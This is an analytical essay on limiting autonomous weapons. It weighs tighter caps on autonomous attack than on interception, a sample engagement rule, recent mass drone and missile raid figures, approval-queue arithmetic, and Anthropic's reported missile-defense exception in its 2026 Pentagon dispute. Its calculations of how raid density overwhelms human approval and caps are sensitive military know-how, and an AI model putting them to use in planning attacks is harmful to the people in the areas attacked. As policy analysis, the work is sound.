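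## The case for limiting attack more tightly than defense

A commander who allows her interceptors forty autonomous engagements and her strike drones two has set an asymmetric cap on her own forces. Supporters of the middle position want the rule itself to make that distinction. It would tightly limit autonomous action against an opponent's forces or territory, and limit interception loosely or not at all.

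Supporters expect a flash war to spread mainly through strikes, because interception gives the other side's systems little to respond to. If a person must approve every strike, the exchange can't move faster than people give approval, however fast the interceptors fire. A tighter cap on attack also avoids having to find one number that suits both interceptors and strike drones.

Limiting autonomous attack more tightly than defense slows counterattacks. A military that wants to destroy launchers before they fire again has to wait for someone to approve each strike, and mobile launchers may be gone by then. Countries with plenty of interceptors could accept that delay more easily than countries whose best defense is to hit the launchers. A country with strong defenses might also feel safer starting a war, and the tighter limits on autonomous attack don't prevent attacks that people have approved.

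### Proposals that come close

No government or organization appears to have proposed a numerical cap that applies to attack but not to interception. The closest proposals favor defense in other ways.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, think the required amount of human control should vary, because a single standard for all weapons will be too loose or too strict. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots. They criticize a Dutch approach that would count planning before the mission as enough control. They would instead set a strict default and let states agree on exceptions based on the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works.

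| Division of work between person and machine | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it |
|---|---|
| A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere (default) |
| A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Everywhere (default) |
| A program selects the target and a person must approve | Attacks on objectives that planners have mapped in advance, and some others where a person has confirmed that no civilians are present |
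| A program selects and engages while a supervisor can abort | Possibly, to defend sites or vehicles with people in them |
| A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Nowhere |

Under these exceptions, a person must approve every attack, but a defensive system may fire unless its supervisor stops it. Amoroso and Tamburrini name Phalanx, Iron Dome and the German MANTIS system as examples. They also hope the exceptions would win over governments that resist a human-control rule because they own such weapons.

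Their scheme gets harder to apply as air defenses change. They argue that learned decision-making and swarming should always push toward more human control. If a system protects a crowded barracks and uses machine learning to recognize drones, its protective role would therefore favor the milder standard, but its use of machine learning would count against it.

In a 2026 paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the requirement if they notified Congress, and the law would exclude "time-critical defensive systems". The group says that people need about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that extra time adds little after about seven. One of its sources is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars,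 so the figures may not apply well to a missile crew.

One person spending five seconds on each engagement could handle twelve a minute, so if fifteen missiles arrived within half a minute, she would get through six. That explains the exclusion for time-critical defensive systems, but the exclusion fits badly with the rest of the paper. Much of the paper's evidence that supervisors come to rubber-stamp the machine's choices is from Patriot, including the 2003 shooting down of a British Tornado jet, when the operator had less than ten seconds. Patriot is plausibly a time-critical defensive system, so the law might not apply to the weapon whose record helps to justify it. Congress could avoid this by excluding particular engagements, such as those against ballistic missiles, instead of whole systems.

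The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a circuit breaker that also restrains attack more than defense, but only after fighting has intensified. The center worries that an aggressor could get what it wants while staying below the breaker's threshold, so it suggests measuring escalation in ways that detect subtler aggression and giving defenders a way to respond in proportion. But a proportionate response could mean either shooting down a missile or bombing its launcher, and the breaker is supposed to prevent the bombing. An aggressor could also seize territory quickly, let the breaker trip, and benefit while the pause delayed the defender's counteroffensive.

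### What SIPRI's scenarios tested

Bruun (2024), in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes an exercise that SIPRI held in Stockholm, in which 22 experts judged imaginary loitering munitions, which circle over an area and dive on a target they find. These weapons attacked tanks, trucks and people on the ground. None intercepted incoming fire, so we can't tell from the exercise whether the experts would have allowed more autonomy for air defense.

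The results can still help decide where to loosen limits. Most participants accepted an autonomous attack on tanks in an area without civilians, even if the weapon could not be recalled. More than half rejected any autonomous attack on objects that are military only by use, such as a pickup truck with a gun mounted on it. They were evenly split on attacks on soldiers in trenches. Their answers depended heavily on how predictable the target, the surroundings and the weapon were, and most objected when more than one of these was unpredictable. A missile flying at a warship far from shore is a fairly predictable target in fairly predictable surroundings, which is a reason to allow more automatic fire there, whether or not it is called defense.

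The attacking state in both scenarios was acting in self-defense, but Bruun does not list self-defense among the factors that shaped the participants' views, which is mild evidence against giving much weight to purpose. But most of the participants were lawyers who specialize in the law of war, which applies equally to both sides whoever started the fighting. Air-defense officers might have answered differently. Bruun also records an American argument that banning these weapons wherever civilians are present could backfire, since an accurate autonomous weapon defending a populated area may endanger fewer civilians than the alternatives.

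### Anthropic's exception for missile defense

In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use the model. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for developing weapons that fire without human involvement.

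Anthropic was willing to make an exception for missile defense. Every version of its proposed contract language would have allowed its models to support "missile defense and similar uses", according to a company spokesman quoted in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026).

The two sides disagree about a conversation between Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Michael asked whether the company would refuse to help if missiles were heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack, an account the spokesman called "patently false". The reports may be about separate conversations, since Albergotti describes hypersonic missiles and an exchange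 in early December, while a defense official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an intercontinental ballistic missile and a meeting in January.

Michael's public remarks, published by SecurityWeek, support Anthropic on the exception. He said the company had offered him one for a Chinese hypersonic missile and then another for a drone swarm. He objected that exceptions don't work, because he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. The Pentagon then insisted on permission for all lawful uses. Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed, but Anthropic resisted.

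Anthropic argued that current AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Reliability alone can't justify an exception for defensive weapons, because an unreliable model used for defense could mistake an airliner for a missile. The exception makes sense if letting a real missile through is usually much worse than firing at something harmless, or if the risk of hitting a bystander is low.

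This negotiation concerned one company's product and involved no limit on the number of engagements, but Michael's complaint applies to any rule that lists permitted defensive uses one at a time. A rule that exempts interception of any uncrewed weapon heading for a defended place would cover both the hypersonic missile and the drone swarm, and probably weapons nobody has built yet. However, people would have to interpret its general terms, possibly in the middle of a raid.

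### RAND's wargame

A wargame also provided evidence that machine speed could cause escalation. RAND, an American research institute, ran it for its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In a simulated conflict involving AI and autonomous systems, players could choose between different autonomy settings for their systems. The systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also used the settings to signal resolve.

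Unlike a comparison with stock trading, a wargame includes people making choices under pressure from an opponent. But a single game can show only that an outcome is possible, not how often it would happen. Players also risk nothing by escalating. RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends further games at the operational and strategic levels.

RAND's findings only partly support the middle position. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis, which is a good reason to have a person approve strikes. But RAND's main lessons from the game don't distinguish interception from attack, so they support general limits on autonomous speed as much as they support an asymmetric cap.

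Under an asymmetric cap, a government that wanted to signal resolve could switch its air defenses to automatic but not its strike drones. Its rival might find that reassuring, or might conclude that the government was preparing its defenses because it was about to attack.

### A sample rule

The illustrative rule below, which no government or organization has proposed, makes the middle position specific enough to test. It governs what a system may do without a person approving the particular engagement.

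1. A system under an operator's supervision may intercept any number of weapons inbound to a defended area.
2. It may do this only against uncrewed targets, such as missiles, shells and drones.
3. It may not engage anything across a border.
4. A person must approve every strike on a launcher, operator or radar.
5. When intercepts pass a set number, the system alerts commanders and keeps firing.
6. A person must approve any engagement near listed nuclear sites, and any engagement of a long-range ballistic missile where time allows.

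The rule is stricter than the exemption in Directive 3000.09 because it allows only uncrewed targets and bans firing across a border. A person can still order a shot at a crewed aircraft or across a border, under the applicable rules of engagement.

The fourth clause is the tight half of the rule. It bans autonomous strikes on the targets it lists. In this clause, "operator" means someone on the enemy's side who launches or steers the incoming weapons. The clause leaves out tanks and warships because the rule focuses on the targets that defenders are most likely to locate with an air-defense network and want to hit during a raid. A general treaty on autonomous weapons would need a limit for other targets too.

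Like a cap, the alert makes somebody check what the system is doing, but the defense keeps firing, so a low alert threshold can't cause the defender to lose a ship.

### The rule in a raid

Suppose a missile battery guards an air base 30 kilometers from a hostile neighbor, and its commander has set the alert at twenty intercepts. One night the neighbor sends eighteen drones, with eight cruise missiles timed to arrive just behind them.

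The battery's radar picks up the drones while they are still over the neighbor's territory, and the battery has to wait. At 180 kilometers an hour the drones need ten minutes to fly from the border to the base, so the delay does little harm. Once they cross, an operator watches as the battery shoots them all down, but nobody has to approve a shot.

Meanwhile a larger aircraft approaches and does not answer the friend-or-foe query. It may have a crew, so the system can't engage it without approval. The operator checks the airline routes and finds no match, but holds fire a little longer, and the aircraft turns away.

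The eight cruise missiles cross the border at 900 kilometers an hour, two minutes from the base. The battery's twenty-first intercept, of the third missile, sets off an alert at headquarters. The battery keeps firing and destroys seven of them, but the last one hits a fuel depot.

By then other sensors have found the trucks that launched the missiles, 50 kilometers inside the neighbor's territory. Armed drones already in the air could destroy them within minutes, but a person has to approve each strike. The duty officer, who has been following the raid since the alert, asks for a new image to make sure they are the right trucks. The image arrives six minutes later and shows that the trucks have left.

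The base has lost its fuel, and the neighbor can use the launchers again. But no machine has struck the neighbor's territory on its own, and the officer can decide what to do next knowing roughly what happened. Under a flat cap of ten, someone would have had to renew the battery's allowance twice, the second time with six missiles still in the air. If the rules had exempted anything a government called defensive, the armed drones might have attacked the trucks without human approval. The sixth clause did not apply because the raid involved no ballistic missiles and no nuclear site.

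### What an enemy could contest

Every clause depends on a classification that an enemy has good reason to contest, either by fooling the sensors during a raid or by disputing the facts afterward. A government could draw its "defended area" as widely as it liked, and its rival could deny that a missile passing through was headed there. An attacker could fly a crewed aircraft among its drones to make the defenders hesitate. Some borders are disputed, and a ship on the high seas has no border nearby. Cheap decoys could set off the alert so often that commanders stop paying attention to it. A published list of nuclear sites would show where the defense reacts more slowly, and would leave out any site that a government kept secret. The phrase "where time allows" requires someone to judge how much time is enough while a missile is on its way.

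Some of these classifications are more reliable than others. A computer can count intercepts and tell which side of an agreed line a target is on. A launcher on the ground is also hard to confuse with a missile in flight, whatever reason a government gives for attacking the launcher. It is much harder to tell whether an aircraft has a crew, or where a missile that can change course is going, because radar measures neither directly.

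The other two positions also require classifications. A general exemption for defense requires a judgment about purpose, which is vaguer than any judgment in the sample rule, and the ICRC's limits require the system to recognize military objects. The sample rule requires narrower judgments but more of them, and its drafters would have to decide what happens when the system can't make one in time. If an uncertain target is treated as crewed, a missile may hit the ship while the operator is still checking, but if it is treated as uncrewed, the system may fire at a passenger plane.

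## How fast defenses must fire: mass raids since 2022 and the arithmetic of human approval

Whether an operator has time to check an uncertain target depends on what else is arriving. The case for exempting defensive fire is strongest if defenses must fire on incoming weapons hundreds of times within minutes. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several raids have involved hundreds of weapons, and a few have involved more than a thousand. But governments usually publish totals for a night or a day, and nobody can tell from a total how many weapons a single battery faced in its worst minute.

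### What governments have reported

Russia's largest drone attack on Ukraine took place on May 13 and 14, 2026. Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky counted 1,567 drones and 56 missiles, according to Libertatea's *Rusia s-a năpustit asupra Ucrainei cu un număr record de drone* (2026). His count covered about 32 hours, from midnight at the start of May 13 until the next morning, according to his statement in HotNews.ro's *După ce a lansat 800 de drone pe timp de zi* (2026). The Ukrainian Air Force counted 1,428 drones in the 24 hours from 8 a.m. on May 13, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Launches Over 1,400 Drones Against Ukraine in One Day* (2026). The air force said defenses stopped 1,362 of them, some by jamming. An unknown number were decoys.

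Ukraine now launches raids of similar size. Russia's Defense Ministry claimed that Russia intercepted 1,336 drones overnight on November 16, 2026, a figure The Kyiv Independent could not verify (*Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia*, 2026). That figure excludes any drones that got through. Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, said that as a rule of thumb about 10 percent get through (Business Standard, *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks*, 2026). If so, Ukraine launched nearly 1,500.

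Iran has fired fewer weapons at Israel, but many were ballistic missiles, which are much faster. *Shielded by Fire* (Cicurel, 2025), written for JINSA, a Washington think tank that advocates closer military cooperation between the United States and Israel, gives figures for the raids of 2024 and 2025. In the war that began on February 28, 2026, the Israeli military counted about 650 ballistic missiles by April 8 (The New Arab, *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles*, 2026). Partway through that war, a military spokesman put the interception rate at 92 percent (Arab News, *Iran has fired 400 missiles at Israel, 92 percent intercepted*, 2026). Iran also attacked Gulf states, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) reported intercepting 152 ballistic missiles and over 500 drones in the first two days (Times of Oman, *UAE air defence intercepts 152 ballistic missiles, over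 500 drones*, 2026).

| Raid or campaign | Reported size | Time covered | Reported share stopped | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran on Israel, April 2024 | About 130 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones | One night | Around 90% of missiles | Cicurel for size; The Times of Israel's *The Israel-Iran war by the numbers, after 12 days of fighting* (2025) for share |
| Iran on Israel, October 2024 | About 200 ballistic missiles, of which 180 reached Israel | One day | Disputed: under half, or around 90% | Cicurel; The Times of Israel |
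| Iran on Israel, June 2025 | 574 ballistic missiles and about 1,084 drones | 12 days | 85% of the missiles that defenders tried to stop | Cicurel |
| Iran on Israel, February–April 2026 | About 650 ballistic missiles | 39 days | About 92% of missiles, as of March 22 | Israeli military |
| Iran on the UAE, February 28–March 1, 2026 | 165 ballistic missiles, two cruise missiles and 541 drones | Two days | 92% of ballistic missiles, 94% of drones | UAE Ministry of Defense |
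| Russia on Ukraine, May 2026 | 1,567 drones and 56 missiles | About 32 hours | 94% of drones, 73% of missiles | Zelensky |
| Ukraine on Russia, November 2026 | At least 1,336 drones | One night | Unknown, since Russia counted only interceptions | Russian Defense Ministry, unverified |

These percentages don't all measure the same thing. In June 2025, Israeli officials told JINSA that 532 missiles threatened Israeli territory, but Israel and the United States tried to intercept only 322. They hit 273 of those, which gives the 85 percent. Cicurel thinks most of the rest failed in flight or landed in open areas. A cap applies to engagements, so the relevant number for that war is at least 322, and higher if crews fired again after a miss.

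The figures for October 2024 are harder to reconcile. Officials told JINSA that about 100 missiles struck Israeli bases, which would mean defenders stopped fewer than half of the 180 that arrived. The 90 percent figure in The Times of Israel may count only the missiles that defenders tried to stop. Israel had evacuated several bases and deliberately let some missiles through to protect its radars, so this raid is poor evidence that slow approvals cause missiles to get past defenses.

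The UAE's figures became less informative as the war went on. On March 10 its defense ministry said that of 262 ballistic missiles detected, two had hit land, 19 had fallen in the sea and its defenses had intercepted the rest. That is an interception rate of 92 percent, or 99 percent if the defenders had ignored the missiles heading for the sea. After that, the ministry reported missiles "engaged" instead of "detected" and stopped saying how many got through (Binnie, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*).

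### From totals to rates

The Ukrainian Air Force's count of 1,428 drones in 24 hours works out to almost exactly one a minute. Zelensky's larger total covers a longer period and works out to about 0.8 a minute. The busiest stretch with a published count was during the day on May 13, when Russia launched 753 drones in ten and a half hours, or 1.2 a minute.

These rates are for a whole country. According to WNYC's *Russian drone and missile barrage destroys apartments in Kyiv, killing 9*, the daytime attack struck about 20 regions. The drones certainly weren't spread evenly over time and place, but if they had been, each region would have faced one every 17 minutes. Even a region with ten times that share would have faced one every 100 seconds on average.

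The situation around Moscow in November was similar. Its mayor said about 600 drones headed for the region between 5 p.m. and 8 a.m., according to UA.News' *The Russian Ministry of Defense reported a record number of Ukrainian drones*. That averages one every 90 seconds. Defenders shot down 191 of them close to the city, or about one every five minutes. People could approve engagements one by one at these average rates, although several drones arriving together would still cause a short rush.

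Ukraine's defenses stopped a larger share of drones during the record raid than on ordinary nights, which suggests that sheer numbers did not overwhelm them. They stopped 95 percent during the 24 hours in May that the Air Force reported on. On the night of November 26, 2026, they stopped 87 of 113 drones (77 percent), according to UNN's *Russian Federation attacked Ukraine with ballistic missiles; 87 of 113 drones neutralized* (2026). Two weeks earlier, they stopped 130 of 163 (80 percent), as Interfax-Ukraine reported.

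Faster drones probably explain part of the difference. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, warned that Russia planned to use jet-powered drones for half its drone strikes and that Ukraine was preparing for drones that fly at 500 kilometers an hour (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%*). By the last full week of November, jets made up nearly 60 percent of the drones Russia launched. Ukraine stopped 77 percent of the jets and 91 percent of the other drones, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. At 500 kilometers an hour, the drones in the sample rule's raid would have reached the air base in less than four minutes instead of ten. The comparison can't separate the effect of speed from that of other changes between May and November, such as the weather or Ukraine's supply of interceptors.

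Ballistic missiles come in tighter bursts. The UAE detected 137 on February 28, 2026, and then, by Binnie's calculation, an average of about nine a day until mid-March. A defense designed for that average would have been far too small for the first day. Even 137 missiles spread evenly over a day would be only one every ten and a half minutes, but ballistic missiles rarely arrive at even intervals.

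The best clues about bursts come from press reports on Israel. The Jerusalem Post estimated that Iran fired around 150 missiles at Israel on February 28, in about ten salvos of a dozen or two each. TRT World's *A numbers game in the sky* (2026) reports that the first salvo had roughly 30 missiles and came at about 11:10 a.m., and that a second followed by 11:28. These times don't show how quickly the first 30 missiles arrived. The defense faced fewer than two a minute if they were spread evenly over the 18 minutes, but 15 a minute if they all arrived within two minutes.

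The Jerusalem Post reported that some rounds in June 2025 involved up to 200 ballistic missiles. JINSA's *Iran has launched 400 ballistic missiles at Israel* gives 200 as the total for the war's first day of launches, so a "round" may have been several salvos. The 180 missiles that reached Israel in October 2024 may be the closest case to hundreds of targets arriving in minutes. If they arrived within half an hour, all of Israel's batteries and the American ships together faced an average of six a minute.

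The public record indicates that a country with many batteries has faced dozens of incoming ballistic missiles within minutes, and perhaps more than a hundred. It doesn't show that any one battery has needed hundreds of engagements in that time. A future attacker could concentrate its fire more than Iran did in 2026. JINSA noted in a later report on that war that Iran spread its attacks across most of the Middle East, which reduced its ability to overwhelm any one target.

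### How many people it takes to approve

Suppose a salvo of 100 ballistic missiles arrives over ten minutes, or ten a minute. If a person takes an assumed 15 seconds to approve an engagement, one operator can approve four a minute, so the salvo needs at least three operators.

The number of operators needed depends heavily on the 15-second approval time. At the five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require, one operator could just keep up. If approval takes 30 seconds because the operator has to call another unit, handling the salvo takes five operators.

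Three operators are enough only if the missiles come at regular intervals. If missiles arrive at random and approval times vary randomly around 15 seconds, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 21 seconds for a free operator, plus an average of 15 seconds for the approval itself. This assumes the attack lasts long enough for the queue to settle. A fourth operator cuts the average wait for a free operator to about three seconds. A defense with just enough operators for the average arrival rate will therefore have missiles awaiting a free operator much of the time.

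The calculation is different when missiles arrive together. If *n* missiles appear at once, each approval takes *t* seconds, and the crew must fire within *w* seconds, the defense needs at least *n* × *t* / *w* operators. Rounding up, 30 missiles with 15-second approvals would require eight operators if the crew had one minute to act, or four if it had two. Radar that detects missiles earlier can therefore reduce the number of operators needed.

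More operators can't help when *w* is shorter than *t*. If a missile appears 10 seconds before the last useful shot, a crew that needs 15 seconds will be late. This is the strongest reason to let a gun like Phalanx fire automatically, and it applies even to a single missile. A slow drone that the radar picks up ten minutes away is a much weaker reason to skip approval, even if a thousand others are flying toward other parts of the country.

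### What a cap costs

If nobody approves more fire once a defense has reached its cap, the cost is simple to estimate. Let *n* be the number of incoming weapons that would hit something worth protecting, *c* the cap, and *p* the kill probability, which is the chance that one engagement destroys its target. The defense engages each weapon once until it runs out of weapons or reaches the cap, whichever comes first. So

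expected leakers = *n* − *p* × min(*n*, *c*)

where min(*n*, *c*) is the smaller of the two numbers. With 100 missiles, a kill probability of 0.9 and a cap of 100, the defense destroys 90 on average and 10 get through. If the cap is 50, it destroys 45 and 55 get through. Below the size of the raid, each engagement that the cap removes adds 0.9 of a leaker on average. At the 85 percent rate that Cicurel reports for June 2025, the two results would be 15 and 57.5.

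A cap on engagements can weaken a defense even when it equals the number of incoming missiles, because misses use up engagements. If there is time to fire again at missiles that survive the first shot, a defense without a cap might engage 100 missiles, miss ten, engage those ten again and miss one. With a cap of 100, it has no engagements left for second shots, so all ten get through. A cap based on the size of an expected raid should therefore allow for second shots.

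The rise from 10 leakers to 55 assumes that nobody renews the allowance. If operators can renew it, the number of additional leakers depends on how quickly they approve more fire. The next table uses the same 100 missiles, cap of 50 and kill probability of 0.9. Operators start approving single engagements when the system reaches the cap, take 15 seconds for each, and must finish by the time the last missile arrives.

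| Operators approving after the cap | Expected leakers, raid spread over ten minutes | Expected leakers, raid spread over one minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 55 |
| One | 37 | 53 |
| Two | 19 | 51 |
| Three | 10 | 50 |

In the ten-minute raid, the second fifty missiles arrive over five minutes, which gives three operators time to approve all the engagements. The cap therefore lets no extra missiles through, and people review half the targets. In the one-minute raid, the second fifty arrive over 30 seconds, and three operators can approve only six engagements.

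In the slower raid, a commander under a cap on automatic engagements would do better to have an operator start approving shots at the beginning than to wait until the cap is used up. One operator can approve 40 engagements in ten minutes while the system handles other missiles automatically. Together with the 50 automatic engagements, that makes 90, so about 19 missiles get through instead of 37.

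The formula treats every engagement as independent, though a radar failure or a new kind of warhead can make many fail together. It also leaves out the interceptor supply, which may run out before the defense reaches its cap.

### Hughes's salvo model

Navies have a better-known way to do this arithmetic. In 1995, Wayne Hughes of the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School published a model of two fleets that fire missiles at each other. For one side's losses, it subtracts the missiles that the defenders can stop from the accurate missiles fired at them, and divides the remainder by the number of hits needed to put a ship out of action:

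ships lost = (*αA* − *zB*) / *x*

Here *A* is the number of attacking ships, and *α* is the number of accurate missiles each one fires. *B* is the number of defending ships, *z* is the number of missiles each one can stop, and *x* is the number of hits needed to disable one. Losses can't fall below zero or exceed the size of the fleet.

Suppose two ships fire ten missiles each at two others, which can each stop ten and survive one hit but not two. The defenders stop all 20 and lose nothing. If a cap limits each defender to stopping eight, four missiles get through, which is enough to disable both ships. Without the cap, the attackers would need 24 missiles to do the same damage. Officers may therefore object to a cap that seems only slightly too low, because a few extra missiles getting through can take a defense near its limit from no losses to total loss.

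The model has this sharp threshold because it assumes ships stop every incoming missile up to their limit and none beyond it. It also assumes that both sides fire their salvos at the same time, that attackers divide their missiles evenly among the targets, and that damage grows in proportion to hits. Real defenses let some weapons through long before they reach a limit, as they did in Ukraine on quiet nights in November. The leaker formula allows for that through *p* but ignores how much damage each leaker does, so a hit on an empty runway counts the same as a hit on the only radar.

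A second equation in Hughes's model gives the attackers' losses, so the model can also show the disadvantage of a cap on attack. If waiting for approval reduces the number of missiles a fleet fires back, more enemy ships survive to fire again, a disadvantage the sample rule accepts.

### Approving groups, or adding crews

A military that wants to keep people involved could have them approve several targets at once. One operator facing 100 missiles in ten minutes has six seconds for each. If she approves them in groups of ten, she has a minute for each group, which she could use to check where the missiles came from and whether anything in the group looks different from the rest.

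In June 2025, Israel and the United States already had some of the equipment that would let a commander approve many engagements with one decision, by accepting a whole plan. According to Cicurel, the Israeli Arrow system combined information from every platform and recommended which units should fire, at what and in what order. The two militaries had also prepared responses in advance.

Group approval works best when the targets are alike and nothing else in the sky resembles them, as with thirty ballistic missiles rising from known launch areas in Iran. It is harder to use against Russia's raids on Ukraine, which mix different weapons. On May 24, 2026, Russia sent 600 drones, more than 50 cruise missiles, 30 ballistic missiles and several other types in overlapping waves, according to 24 Канал's *Понад 8 000 ракет і дронів за місяць* (2026). Ukraine also has its own aircraft and interceptor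 drones in the air during raids, so an operator who approved everything in one sector might approve a shot at a friendly pilot. She could instead approve the ballistic missiles as a group and check the slower targets, which are more likely to be misidentified, one by one.

The drawback is that an operator who approves a group also approves any mistake in it. If the system has labeled an airliner as one of ten drones, she will have spent only a tenth of her review time on it. A rule could require the system to leave out any track it can't classify with high confidence, but this wouldn't prevent the worst errors, which are wrong classifications made with high confidence.

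Adding crews avoids that problem, and Ukraine's defense already divides the work among many teams. Ukrinform's *Air defense neutralizes 41 missiles, 652 drones in massive overnight attack* lists aircraft, missile units, jamming units, drone units and mobile fire groups among those that fought on the night of May 13. 24 Канал reports that interceptor drones made more than 40 percent of Ukraine's drone kills on May 24. If a pilot steers each interceptor to its target, the kill wouldn't count toward a cap.

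Crews also get tired. The May 13 raid lasted more than 30 hours, and defenders had only short pauses to rest and repair equipment. If a battery needs three people approving shots at all times, in eight-hour shifts, a 32-hour raid takes twelve people. Three tired operators might approve everything on the screen, which would satisfy the cap without much checking.

Several operators also have to divide the targets among themselves. If they all choose freely, two of them may approve shots at the same missile while another goes unanswered. Giving each operator a sector prevents this, but one operator can be overloaded if the attacker sends most of its missiles through a single sector. Software can instead assign each new target to whoever is free, but then all the operators depend on the same software.

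For drone raids like those in Ukraine, adding operators and dividing the work better among them could probably replace an exemption in most places. For a dense ballistic salvo, approving intercepts in groups looks more promising than adding operators, because approving them individually for 100 missiles in one minute would require 25 people, each approving one every 15 seconds. Neither group approval nor extra operators would help a ship that has ten seconds to act.

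### The records that would settle the required rate

Minute-by-minute logs from individual batteries would settle most of this. For each target, a log would have to record when the radar first detected it, when the system classified it, when a person approved the shot, and the last moment when firing could still have worked. It would also have to record whether the system was in automatic mode and whether the crew fired again after a miss. Researchers could then count how many targets were waiting for a decision at the same time, which nobody can work out from a national total.

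Interviews are a poor substitute for recorded engagement times. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025) draws on interviews with US personnel who helped defend Israel in April 2024. They can explain what confused them and what they would change, but few could say from memory how many seconds they had for a given target.

Militaries will want to keep such logs secret for the same reason they keep their rules of engagement secret. But they could give old logs to outside inspectors, or publish only the share of minutes in which a battery had more than, say, four targets waiting.

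The most useful test would replay a real raid with a delay added. Analysts could take the logs of a battery that fired automatically, add 15 seconds to each shot, and count the targets it would then have engaged too late. They could repeat this with group approval, with a second operator, and with different caps. If few targets got through, the battery didn't need an exemption for that raid. If many did, analysts would be able to tell from the logs whether the crew had lacked people or time.

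## Where interception ends and counterattack begins

The time a crew has to approve a shot depends on the target. Governments use the word "defense" for everything from destroying a warhead seconds before impact to bombing missiles that are still in storage. The farther a target is from the place under attack, the more likely it is that people are inside or beside it, and the longer the defender usually has to decide.

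### From the warhead to the depot

| What the defender does | Where the target usually is | People aboard or nearby | Time for a person to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys a warhead as it falls | Above the defended place | Nobody aboard, but debris can hit people below | Sometimes a few seconds |
| Shoots down a drone far from its target | Over the defender's territory, the sea or a neighboring country | Nobody aboard | Several minutes |
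| Shoots down the aircraft that carries a missile | Often over the attacker's own territory | A crew, in most cases | Minutes, until the aircraft releases the missile |
| Jams or destroys the radar that guides the attack | On the attacker's territory, a ship or an aircraft | Operators | Minutes or longer |
| Fires back at the gun or launcher | On territory the attacker holds | A crew, and possibly civilians | Minutes, until the launcher drives away |
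| Destroys missiles before launch | In depots, tunnels or launch sites | Soldiers and technicians, and possibly civilians | Often hours or days |

The figure for the falling warhead comes from NDTV's *Hitting A Bullet With A Bullet*, which describes warheads arriving at five to ten times the speed of sound. The other times are rough estimates.

Shooting down the aircraft that carries a missile is a much bigger step than shooting down a drone. In one November raid, Russia released three Kinzhal missiles from the airspace over its own Lipetsk region, according to Odessa Journal's *Air defense forces neutralized one Kinzhal missile and 115 drones*. To stop them before launch, Ukraine would have had to kill airmen deep inside Russia. In wargames and surveys summarized by The Forge, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that losing a drone tends to provoke milder retaliation than losing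 a crewed aircraft.

A late approval also has different consequences in a counterattack. When an operator approves an interception too late, the missile lands. Approving a strike on a launcher too late lets the launcher escape, and it may fire again, but the delay doesn't affect whether the missile already in the air gets through. The hard case is a launcher that is about to fire, because waiting could then kill as many people as a late interception. But a machine that struck first would be acting on a guess about what the crew meant to do.

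### Why militaries want to hit the archer

Officers often describe attacks on launchers as shooting the archer instead of the arrows. Roman (2026), in *Hunt the archer, not the arrow*, argues that destroying a launcher prevents all its later launches and saves the interceptors the defender would have used against them. He gives the cost of a Patriot interceptor as about $4 million. If a launcher would have fired ten more missiles, and the defender would have used two interceptors on each, destroying it saves 20 interceptors, or about $80 million.

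The argument gets stronger as interceptors run out. Suppose a defender has 40 left and uses two per missile, so it can engage 20 missiles. Against five launchers that each fire once a night, its interceptors last four nights. If it destroys two of the launchers first, they last six. A defender with thousands of interceptors could ignore those two launchers for months.

The United States has moved toward the first situation. It had about a third of its prewar Patriot interceptors left by late July 2026, according to estimates in Breaking Defense's *Army needs ‘comprehensive missile defeat strategy’ to address air defense challenges* (2026). But it has also used up many of the weapons it would fire at launchers. CFR's *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* reports that stocks of two Army ground-attack missiles, ATACMS and the newer PrSM, are nearly exhausted.

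### What launcher hunts have achieved

Mobile launchers are hard to find. Iraq fired about 88 modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991, according to the Atlantic Council, despite an intense hunt for the launchers. Roman, who favors such hunts, concedes that nobody has confirmed that an air strike destroyed even one mobile launcher in that war.

The campaign against Iran in 2026 went better, at least at first. Bloomberg's *Iran’s Missile Launcher Arsenal Holds Steady Despite Strikes* (2026) reports that Israel estimated it had destroyed two-thirds of Iran's launchers, and that US Central Command said missile and drone attacks had fallen by more than 80 percent. But Israel's estimate was barely higher than the previous week's 60 percent, despite constant airstrikes. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that Iran might be firing less to preserve its launchers, so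 the drop in attacks doesn't measure how many launchers were destroyed. The defender still benefits when launch crews stay hidden, but only temporarily.

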